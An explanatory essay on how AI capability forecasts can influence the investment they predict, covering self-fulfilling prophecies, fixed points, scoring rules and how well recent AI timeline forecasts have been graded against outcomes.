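# How to judge AI forecasts that influence the investment they predict

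## How a forecast can change the thing it predicts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of capability. The level may be narrow, such as writing a large program without human help. The timelines that attract most attention are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a date means little without the forecaster's definition. Some forecasters give a single year, others a range, and many give a probability, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2035.

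Investors, company founders, researchers and officials read AI forecasts, and some of them act on what they read. Their actions can speed up or delay AGI, so publishing a forecast may change when AGI arrives, whereas an eclipse forecast has no effect on the eclipse. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Performative forecasts are hard to grade because a forecaster who correctly predicted AGI in 2035 may have understood the technology, may have helped raise the money that built it, or both.

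### From a timeline to a capability and back

Suppose a respected forecaster publishes that 50% figure. Readers who had expected AGI in their grandchildren's time start to expect it during their own careers. A fund that would have bought property invests in an AI company instead. The company buys computing power and hires people who would otherwise have gone into physics or finance. A competitor that doesn't want to fall behind starts its own project. With more hardware, staff and parallel attempts, AI reaches a given level sooner than it otherwise would have. When AGI arrives in 2034, the forecaster appears to have predicted it well.

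Any link in this chain can fail. Readers may not believe the forecast, or may have planned to spend the money anyway. Money may buy little progress if progress depends on a new idea. A forecast can also raise investment sharply without advancing the technology much. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), by the sociologist Michael Biggs, describes something similar in investment bubbles. People believe that a scheme pays high returns, so they invest. Their money pays the earlier investors, which makes the scheme more credible and draws in more money. The belief makes itself true for a while, then proves false when the scheme collapses. An AI timeline could likewise set off an investment boom on schedule and still be wrong about the technology.

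A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. For example, a forecast of dangerous AI by 2035 might lead governments to restrict AI development, so that dangerous AI doesn't arrive by then and the forecaster looks like an alarmist.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gave this pattern its usual name. The sociologist Robert K. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the outset but provokes behaviour that makes it come true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank with plenty of liquid assets is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others into joining it, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton thought this pattern was peculiar to human affairs, noting that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. In another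 of his examples, which is closer to the case of rival AI projects, two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable, each responds to the other's "defensive" preparations with more of its own, and the stockpiles help to bring on the war.

Merton worried most about what people conclude after a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true. The prophet cites events as proof of having been right from the beginning, and the mistake persists because the events did happen. Merton called this a "reign of error". In a footnote he also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. Most writers now call this a self-defeating prophecy. For example, a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and it fills up.

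AI timelines fit Merton's strict definition badly because it requires a prediction to start out false, and a timeline may not. For example, AGI might have had a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 before anyone published a timeline, and a 45% chance afterwards. It makes more sense to treat self-fulfillment as a matter of degree. A self-fulfilling forecast makes its own outcome more likely and is right at least partly for that reason, while a self-defeating forecast makes its own outcome less likely.

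Biggs makes a similar change to the definition, allowing the belief to be "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. For example, a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted and teaches the pupil better, and the pupil does well. The belief caused the success, rather than just correctly predicting it, if the pupil would have done badly had the same teacher expected little. Psychologists can test this by telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils have unusual promise. Nobody can run such a test on the history of a technology, because it happens only once.

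Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on. The depositors think the bank failed because it was unsound. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs does not count the convention as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies that knowingly plan around a common AI timeline would be more like the drivers than the depositors.

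### Causing an outcome and being correct about it

People often confuse the claim that a performative forecast caused its outcome, or helped to, with the claim that the forecast was correct once everybody had reacted to it. Either claim can be true without the other, and notation makes this easier to see.

When a forecaster publishes a probability *p*, the true probability after people react is *f*(*p*), where *f* is called the response function. A published probability is a fixed point if it is still correct after the reaction, meaning that *f*(*p*) = *p*.

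For an event that nobody can influence, such as the return of a comet, *f*(*p*) is the same number for every *p*. A forecaster who publishes that number is at a fixed point but has had no effect on the event. A forecast can also have a large effect without being at a fixed point. Suppose AGI by 2035 would have a 20% chance if the forecaster published nothing. The forecaster publishes 70%, investment increases, and the chance rises to 40%. The forecast has doubled the probability of AGI by 2035 but is still 30 percentage points too high.

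A forecast's influence depends on how *f*(*p*) differs from what the probability would have been with no forecast or a different one, while its correctness depends on whether *f*(*p*) matches *p*. If the forecaster in the example had published 40%, and that had also moved the true chance from 20% to 40%, the forecast would have been both influential and exactly right. Someone who knows only that AGI arrived cannot tell which of these cases occurred.

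### When a published forecast can be right

Economists once disputed whether an influential forecast could be correct at all. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it could not, because any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change economic activity and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

Two papers published in 1954 examined when a public forecast can influence events and still come true. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices. Suppliers base their expectations partly on a published price forecast, and those expectations affect how much they supply, which affects the price. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public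 predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them. Both papers concluded that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome stays within bounds and people's reactions are continuous, so that a slightly different forecast produces only a slightly different result.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a pencil drawing. The bottom of a square shows the published probability, from 0 to 1, and the side shows the resulting true probability on the same scale. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line showing how the true probability depends on the published one starts somewhere on the left edge, where the forecaster publishes 0, and ends somewhere on the right edge, where the forecaster publishes 1. If the line is unbroken and stays within the square, it must touch the diagonal, and wherever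 it does, the published probability matches the resulting true probability. In symbols, if *f*(*p*) is the true probability after the forecaster publishes *p*, then *f*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1, so if *f* is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1.

When the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once published. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the published probability of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without distancing the outbreak always comes. Any forecast above 50%, such as 80%, therefore makes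 the true probability 0, while any other forecast, such as 30%, makes it 1, so no published probability can match the true one.

The response curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it can miss the diagonal entirely only by jumping downward across it. A forecaster may therefore have no correct forecast to publish if people respond abruptly to warnings, as when a high forecast triggers a clampdown. If the curve jumps upward instead, as when investors rush to invest once a forecast passes some threshold, there is always at least one correct forecast.

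Randomising forecasts partly solves this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can match outcomes on average, even if people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast. In the Covid example, the forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 49% or 51%. The outbreak would then occur half the time, matching the average forecast of 50%. A check that grouped nearby forecasts together would find no error, but the forecasts would be of little help to officials because an outbreak would follow every forecast of 49% and none of 51%.

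The 1954 result shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the correct figure depends on how far the public believes the forecaster. A half-believed forecast produces a different outcome from a fully believed one, so the correct figure differs too, and a forecaster who does not know how far the public believes them may never find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

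### A bank run with three correct forecasts

The pencil line may also cross the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, return to Merton's subject with an example of this kind. A newspaper publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability after they have read it is

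*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9).

The product is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and at those values *f*(*p*) = *p*, so the newspaper can correctly publish 10%, 60% or 90%. Publishing 0% would be incorrect because the true chance of a run would then be 8.1%. Publishing 100% would also be incorrect because the true chance would be 94.6%.

When the newspaper's forecast slightly misses a fixed point, the effect depends on the slope of the response function at that fixed point, which is how much the true probability moves for each point of change in the published one. Readers damp the error if the slope is below 1 and amplify it if the slope is above 1.

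| Fixed point | Slope there | Newspaper publishes | True probability becomes | Distance from the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 12% | 10.9% | shrinks from 2 points to 0.9 |
| 60% | 1.225 | 62% | 62.4% | grows from 2 points to 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 88% | 88.7% | shrinks from 2 points to 1.3 |

The newspaper could correct its forecast repeatedly, each time publishing the probability that its last figure produced, while readers kept responding by the same rule. If it started at 30%, its next figures would be 24.6%, 19.5%, 15.5%, 12.7% and 11.2%, settling towards 10%. If it started at 70%, they would be 71.8%, 73.8%, 75.9%, 78.1% and 80.3%, climbing towards 90%. The forecast would stay at 60% only if the newspaper published exactly that figure.

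Two newspapers could therefore publish forecasts of 10% and 90% for the same bank with the same depositors, and each could be right if its forecast were the one people read. Being right would not show that either newspaper understood the bank's finances better. Palacio-Vera reaches a related conclusion about groups whose members all do what they expect the others to do. If such a group fully believes the forecaster, the forecaster can predict correctly in public even when a correct private prediction is impossible.

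The same could in principle happen to a sceptic and an enthusiast forecasting "AGI by 2035" instead of a bank run. But the formula is invented, and the result depends on its steep middle section. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if the slope stays below some bound less than 1, there is exactly one fixed point. For an AI timeline to have several, raising the published forecast by one percentage point would have to raise the true chance of AGI by more than one percentage point, at least over some range. That seems a large effect to expect from one forecaster's update, though it is easier to imagine from a shift in opinion across a whole industry.

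### How forecasters ordinarily keep score

All this matters for grading because the standard ways of marking probability forecasts grew up around events like rain.

One standard is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this takes many forecasts, and the arrival of AGI is a single event, so a forecaster's calibration on AI has to be measured on many smaller predictions. Calibration also doesn't show whether the forecaster influenced the outcomes. Perdomo observes that the data from a calibrated forecaster who steadily shapes outcomes can look just like the data from one who only predicts well.

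The Brier score marks forecasts one at a time. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Suppose the forecaster really believes 70%. Reporting 70% then gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, and retreating to 50% also gives 0.25. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score from reporting *p* is

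*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot change the left-hand term, which reflects how uncertain the event is, but can make the right-hand term zero by reporting *p* = *q*. A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting earns the best expected score.

The argument requires *q* to stay fixed while the forecaster chooses *p*. In a letter, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) described the problem behind his 1956 paper on the value of information. A client pays a weatherman based on the forecast probabilities and the weather that follows, and wants a payment rule that will lead the weatherman to report his actual beliefs. Boeken and colleagues point out that the 1956 paper already lists the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. This assumption is safe enough for weather. But for a performative forecast, *q* is *f*(*p*),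 so changing the report changes both terms of the formula, and honest reporting is no longer guaranteed.

The newspaper's three correct forecasts are fixed points, where the right-hand term is zero, so the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. Lower scores are better, so the score favours the 10% and 90% forecasts over the 60% one, although all three are correct. It also does not reflect the difference between 10% and 90%, which matters to the depositors.

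### Four views of a good forecast

People who disagree about how to grade an influential AI timeline mostly hold one of four views:

1. Judge it by what happened: if AGI came when the forecaster expected it, the forecast was a good one, whatever brought AGI about.
2. Judge it by what happened given the investment that followed: the forecaster should state how much money and computing power the date assumes, and answer for the link between that spending and the capability.
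3. Judge it by the effects of publishing it: a forecast is an act with consequences, and an accurate one that set off a reckless race may have been worse than silence.
4. Judge it by how well it served as a shared target, a published expectation that many organisations use to time their own plans, as chipmakers did with Moore's law.

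## The case for judging forecasts by what happened

The simplest way to judge a forecast is to wait until its date and see whether it came true. Pollsters and weather services face this test all the time. People who want AI forecasters to face it too can accept that AI timelines influence investment and argue that a forecaster ought to take that influence into account.

### Why influence need not excuse an error

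A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 is making a claim about the actual world, where people read forecasts and act on them. If readers' reactions matter, the forecaster should allow for them, just as an oil price forecaster has to allow for how producers will respond to the price. The 1954 results on public predictions support this argument by showing that some forecast will still be correct once published, unless people react abruptly, as in the Covid example. The audience's reaction is therefore not in itself an excuse for getting the forecast wrong.

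Forecasters also had to predict investment. Someone who knew in 2020 exactly how much computing power AGI would need, but assumed that nobody would pay for it, would have forecast AGI too late. Their understanding of the engineering would have been little help to a student choosing a career or an official planning a budget.

Outcomes are also easy to check, since anyone can look up a benchmark score or a company's reported revenue. There is no record of how good AI would have been in 2026 if investors had spent half as much, or if a famous forecast had never appeared, so a forecaster who was wrong can usually imagine some such world in which they would have been right.

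### How graders have kept score

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about how AI might develop from mid-2025 through 2027. By the end of that period in the story, AI that automates its own research has led to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The story includes many dates and numbers so that readers can check it.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". If the scenario reached a milestone after 12 months and the real world took 16, the pace would be 75%. The overall pace was roughly 65%, but it depended on the averaging method. Averaging within subjects first, and then across them, gave 58% to 66%. The team did this because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it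 didn't want one subject to dominate the grade. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data, the team put the pace at 70% to 90% and used about 75% as its single figure.

Most other graders compare the median answer in a survey with the result. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress about a year ahead, to the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were mostly junior, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers a wider range of opinion, with regular surveys of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

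In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several of these groups, along with AI researchers, company leaders and himself, over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He estimated that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

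The table sorts some of the graded forecasts into inputs (spending and computing power), commercial results, and capabilities. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, FrontierMath a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Cybench a set of professional cybersecurity exercises. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

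| Kind | Forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | *AI 2027*: growth in computing power during 2025 | Mostly on pace | About right |
| Commercial | AI Digest survey: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Commercial | *AI 2027*: leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
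| Commercial | *AI 2027*: leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Commercial | Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Capability | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Capability | AI Digest survey: 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
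| Capability | AI Digest survey: 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| Capability | AI researchers: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |

### Money, revenue and capabilities

Recent forecasters have done well on inputs such as computing power, where the AI Futures Project found only one possible shortfall. It doubted that, by early 2026, any company had trained a model with much more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. This estimate was very uncertain because companies disclose so little about the computing power they use for training.

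Forecasts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since started an investment fund, also did well. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) predicted that investment would accelerate towards a trillion dollars. It also predicted that effective compute (computing power adjusted upward for more efficient algorithms) would grow about tenfold a year, with roughly threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Effective compute grew at about that rate over the first year, and by mid-2026 investment had exceeded the series' projections.

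Forecasters in an earlier period made the opposite mistake. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 questions from a forecasting contest that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Contestants overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers but underestimated benchmark scores. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so those questions are weak evidence about AI. Most of the 69 questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, when AI companies were spending far less than they do now.

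Revenue grew more than even enthusiasts expected. The AI Digest survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion a year, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI concluded that this explained only part of the miss. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far short of the actual $30.4 billion. Todd's median forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may instead be too high.

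The accuracy of capability forecasts depended greatly on who made them. The AI Digest respondents, who expected fast progress, were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the actual result was 80.9%. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and very close on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which 1 represents a human expert's score. They predicted 1.1 on RE-Bench, and the best model reached 1.13.

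More typical experts expected much slower progress than occurred. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score came from solving five of 15 problems, which is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of several years.

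Forecasts from 2022 show the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions of 169 experts and superforecasters with what later happened. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

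The largest error concerned mathematics. The AI researchers whose median forecast was 2054 gave their answers in December 2024. Less than two years later, OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. By October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance, and when he did so in July 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

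Forecasters did not underestimate everything. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did. Most forecasters also expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

### Verdicts that did not last

A grade given halfway through a forecast's term can go out of date within months. In June 2026, two years after *Situational Awareness* appeared, a public scorecard listed three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade. It also described AI revenue as well behind the essay's rough figure of $100 billion a year, since the most generous estimate was then about $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion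 a year. Neither had reached that rate alone, so the essay was still too optimistic if it meant the figure for a single company.

One of the open predictions was AGI by 2027, which for Aschenbrenner meant models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The compiler left it open partly because AI had not yet shown that it could carry out research by itself from start to finish. The autumn's results in mathematics have removed that objection, at least for one field, although the prediction's deadline is still a year away. The prediction rated wrong was that open-source AI would fade, and it still looks wrong, because developers keep releasing open models that are only months behind the best private ones.

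The grade for *AI 2027* changed even faster. In August the AI Futures Project thought reality was furthest behind the scenario on two measures, public attention to AI and how much AI was speeding up AI research. Then METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the probability of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

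Lifland and colleagues now think AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of such AI in 2027 below 50% (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). He also complains that many people who revised their forecasts after METR's report could have done so months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

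The forecasters' own dates have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone judging a forecaster by outcomes therefore has to decide which version to grade. The fairest choice is probably the version people were reading and acting on at the time, even if the forecaster later improved it.

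### Self-grading and selection

Forecasters know best what they meant by a forecast, but they also have an interest in how it is graded. In grading its scenario, the AI Futures Project had to make many choices that could have gone either way. In August it dropped older predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. That removed the miss on SWE-bench Verified, but it also removed predictions about computing power in late 2025, a subject on which the scenario had done well.

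Some of the team's choices made its grade worse. After publishing the scenario, the team lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then similar to its original estimate for the start of the scenario, which made progress look very slow. Part of the error came from that original estimate being too high, but the team still counted it.

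It can also be unclear which prediction to grade. METR's measure of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model. But the graph the team published with the scenario contained an error, and the measure grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown there. Readers who relied on the graph got a worse forecast than the model had produced.

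The headline grade of 75% understates how well the actual beliefs of Kokotajlo and colleagues have held up. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought reality would probably progress more slowly than the story.

Graders without a stake in the forecast still face the problem of deciding whose forecasts to include. By September 2026 the website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. They included Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This record can be consistent with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because the site collects the most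 attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and marks them as hits or misses. It counts a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true, whereas Todd looked at how late predictions were.

Graders also tend to favour claims with numbers. The 75% figure for *AI 2027* leaves out the scenario's prediction that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the lead at the end of 2025 was at most two months. It also leaves out the prediction that China would have merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project believes has not happened. A government deciding how to respond to foreign competitors would care more about these two claims than about a benchmark score.

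Accuracy on short-term questions is also weak evidence of who is right about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 2022 questions that have since resolved and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. One reason, Epoch AI points out, is that two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether those scores bring AGI any closer.

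LEAP experts still disagree widely about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that such a system exists, assuming they agree on it before 2100. The middle half of the experts' typical range ran from 2039 to 2065. No benchmark result so far can show where in that range the date falls, or whether it falls well before 2039.

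### Did the forecasts make themselves come true?

A forecast that came true may have been only one of several that could have come true, as in the bank-run example. If AI timelines work the same way, a good grade for *AI 2027* doesn't prove that its authors understood AI better than someone who predicted slow progress, because the slower forecast might also have come true if investors had believed it. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't settle this, since we see only what happened under the beliefs investors actually held.

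The pattern of a forecast's errors offers some clues about whether it brought about its own success. Such a forecast should affect money before anything else, so it should be most accurate about spending and company valuations, and less accurate about capabilities, which also depend on whether the research works. *AI 2027* partly fits this pattern, since in early 2026 computing power was mostly on schedule while several measures of capability were behind.

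Revenue is harder to explain as a result of the forecast. Investors who get carried away by a forecast can quickly raise a company's valuation, but they can't make customers pay for its products. If excitement had been driving the boom, valuations should have run ahead of revenue. Instead, at the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the figure in *AI 2027*, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, while its valuation had reached the predicted level four months late. By September 2026, the leading company's revenue was $65 billion, some 70% above the scenario's $38 billion, and the forecast gave customers no obvious reason to spend more than it predicted.

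This is evidence against a pure investment bubble of the sort Biggs described, but it doesn't rule out a slower process in which forecasts helped raise money for better models, which then attracted paying customers.

Defenders of grading by outcomes reply more broadly that most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The superforecasters who filled in a questionnaire in 2022 had little influence over AI companies, and if anything their low expectations should have discouraged investment. AI still progressed faster than they forecast. If publishing expectations simply moved outcomes closer to them, progress should have ended up nearer to what most people predicted.

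A sceptic could answer that some forecasts influence investment far more than others. Perhaps a few enthusiasts persuaded investors to spend heavily, and everyone else predicted progress that was too slow because they didn't expect that spending. This could well explain part of the error in the 2022 forecasts. Someone who judges by outcomes would still mark those forecasters down for failing to predict the investment.

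The same explanation works poorly for more recent errors. LEAP surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the best measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had been using that model internally since February, so the panel's forecasts could not have affected it.

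Todd gives more ordinary reasons for his own mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he was unsure whether the change would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so he should have expected a model at 10% to reach 20% next, but he expected about 12%. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The investment boom was already plain to see when he made that forecast, but he still underestimated how much progress it would bring.

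## The case for judging forecasts given the investment that followed

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low because he underestimated what investment would achieve. The imagined forecaster of 2020, who thought nobody would pay for the computing power AGI needed, was wrong about the investment itself. Both expected progress to come later than it did, and readers couldn't tell from the dates alone which mistake each had made.

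One remedy is to split an AI timeline into a forecast of investment and a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of the capability at a stated level of investment. Graders then score the two separately, so a forecaster who is right about the technology but wrong about investors gets credit for the part they got right, and a forecast that attracts a lot of investment doesn't get credit for technical insight just because the money came.

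### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that investment in AI will be high. The forecaster gives a certain capability a 70% chance of arriving by a stated date if investment is high, and a 10% chance if it is low. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the forecaster publishes 40%.

Investors read this and become more willing to invest, which raises the chance of high investment to 90%. The true probability of the capability is now 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. The published figure is 24 points too low, although the forecaster made no mistake about the technology. The 70% and the 10% are still correct because the forecast changed how much money went into AI but not what a given amount of money could do.

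If investment does turn out to be high, the Brier scores are as follows (lower is better):

| Forecast | Score if the capability arrives | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% overall | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 70% given high investment | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The conditional forecast of 70% scores better on average than the forecast of 40%. But if the capability fails to arrive, it scores much worse, even though 70% was the correct probability. Graders would need many forecasts of this kind before they could learn much from the scores.

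Because the investment forecast is 50%, it scores 0.25 whatever investors do. It was accurate until publishing it changed the odds of investment. So splitting the timeline confines the feedback to the part about investors but doesn't remove it.

The 10% forecast gets no score, since nobody finds out what would have happened with low investment, but it is needed to work out how far the forecast fulfilled itself. A second forecaster might agree about the 70% but give the capability a 60% chance even with low investment. If investment is high, both forecasters get the same score for capability, though they disagree about how much difference the money made. By the first forecaster's estimates, raising the chance of high investment from 50% to 90% raised the chance of the capability from 40% to 64%, while by the second's it raised that chance only from 65% to 69%.

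### What the condition has to cover

Conditional forecasts can work where ordinary ones are bound to fail. In the Covid example, no single published probability of an outbreak could be correct. Boeken and colleagues point out that two conditional forecasts can both be correct, one that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and one that there will be none with it. Both remain true when officials choose distancing.

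This works because the Covid forecast affects the outbreak only through the officials' decision. Boeken and colleagues consider someone who knows which things influence which, but not how strongly. Their Theorem 1 shows that this person can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. For AI, this means that once we know how much companies invested, knowing what the forecaster published must not improve our prediction of whether the capability will arrive. If some route stays open, a correct forecast may still exist, depending on how people react.

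Accounting for investment probably doesn't account for every way an AI forecast can affect the outcome. A forecast that AGI is near might persuade talented physicists to join AI companies for no more pay than they would get elsewhere. Companies might stop publishing their methods, which would slow their rivals. Governments might restrict large training runs, or companies that feared losing a race might cut short their safety tests. In each case the same spending would produce a different result. A forecaster could make the forecast conditional on staff, secrecy, regulation and racing as well as investment, but if each of these five could be high or low, there would be 32 combinations, and only one would happen.

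Hidden knowledge causes a subtler problem. Suppose there is an even chance that the leading companies have privately found a better method. If they have, they raise a lot of money and the capability has a 90% chance of being achieved. If they haven't, investors stay away and the chance is 10%. A forecast of "90% given high investment" is then correct. Now suppose an exciting forecast persuades investors to fund the companies whether or not they have the method, and the money gives companies without it a 50% chance. The chance given high investment falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The exciting forecast affected the capability only through investment, yet it made "90% given high investment" wrong because high investment was no longer a sign of a hidden discovery. Boeken and colleagues' requirement also excludes such cases, because it doesn't allow anything unmeasured to affect both the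 condition and the outcome.

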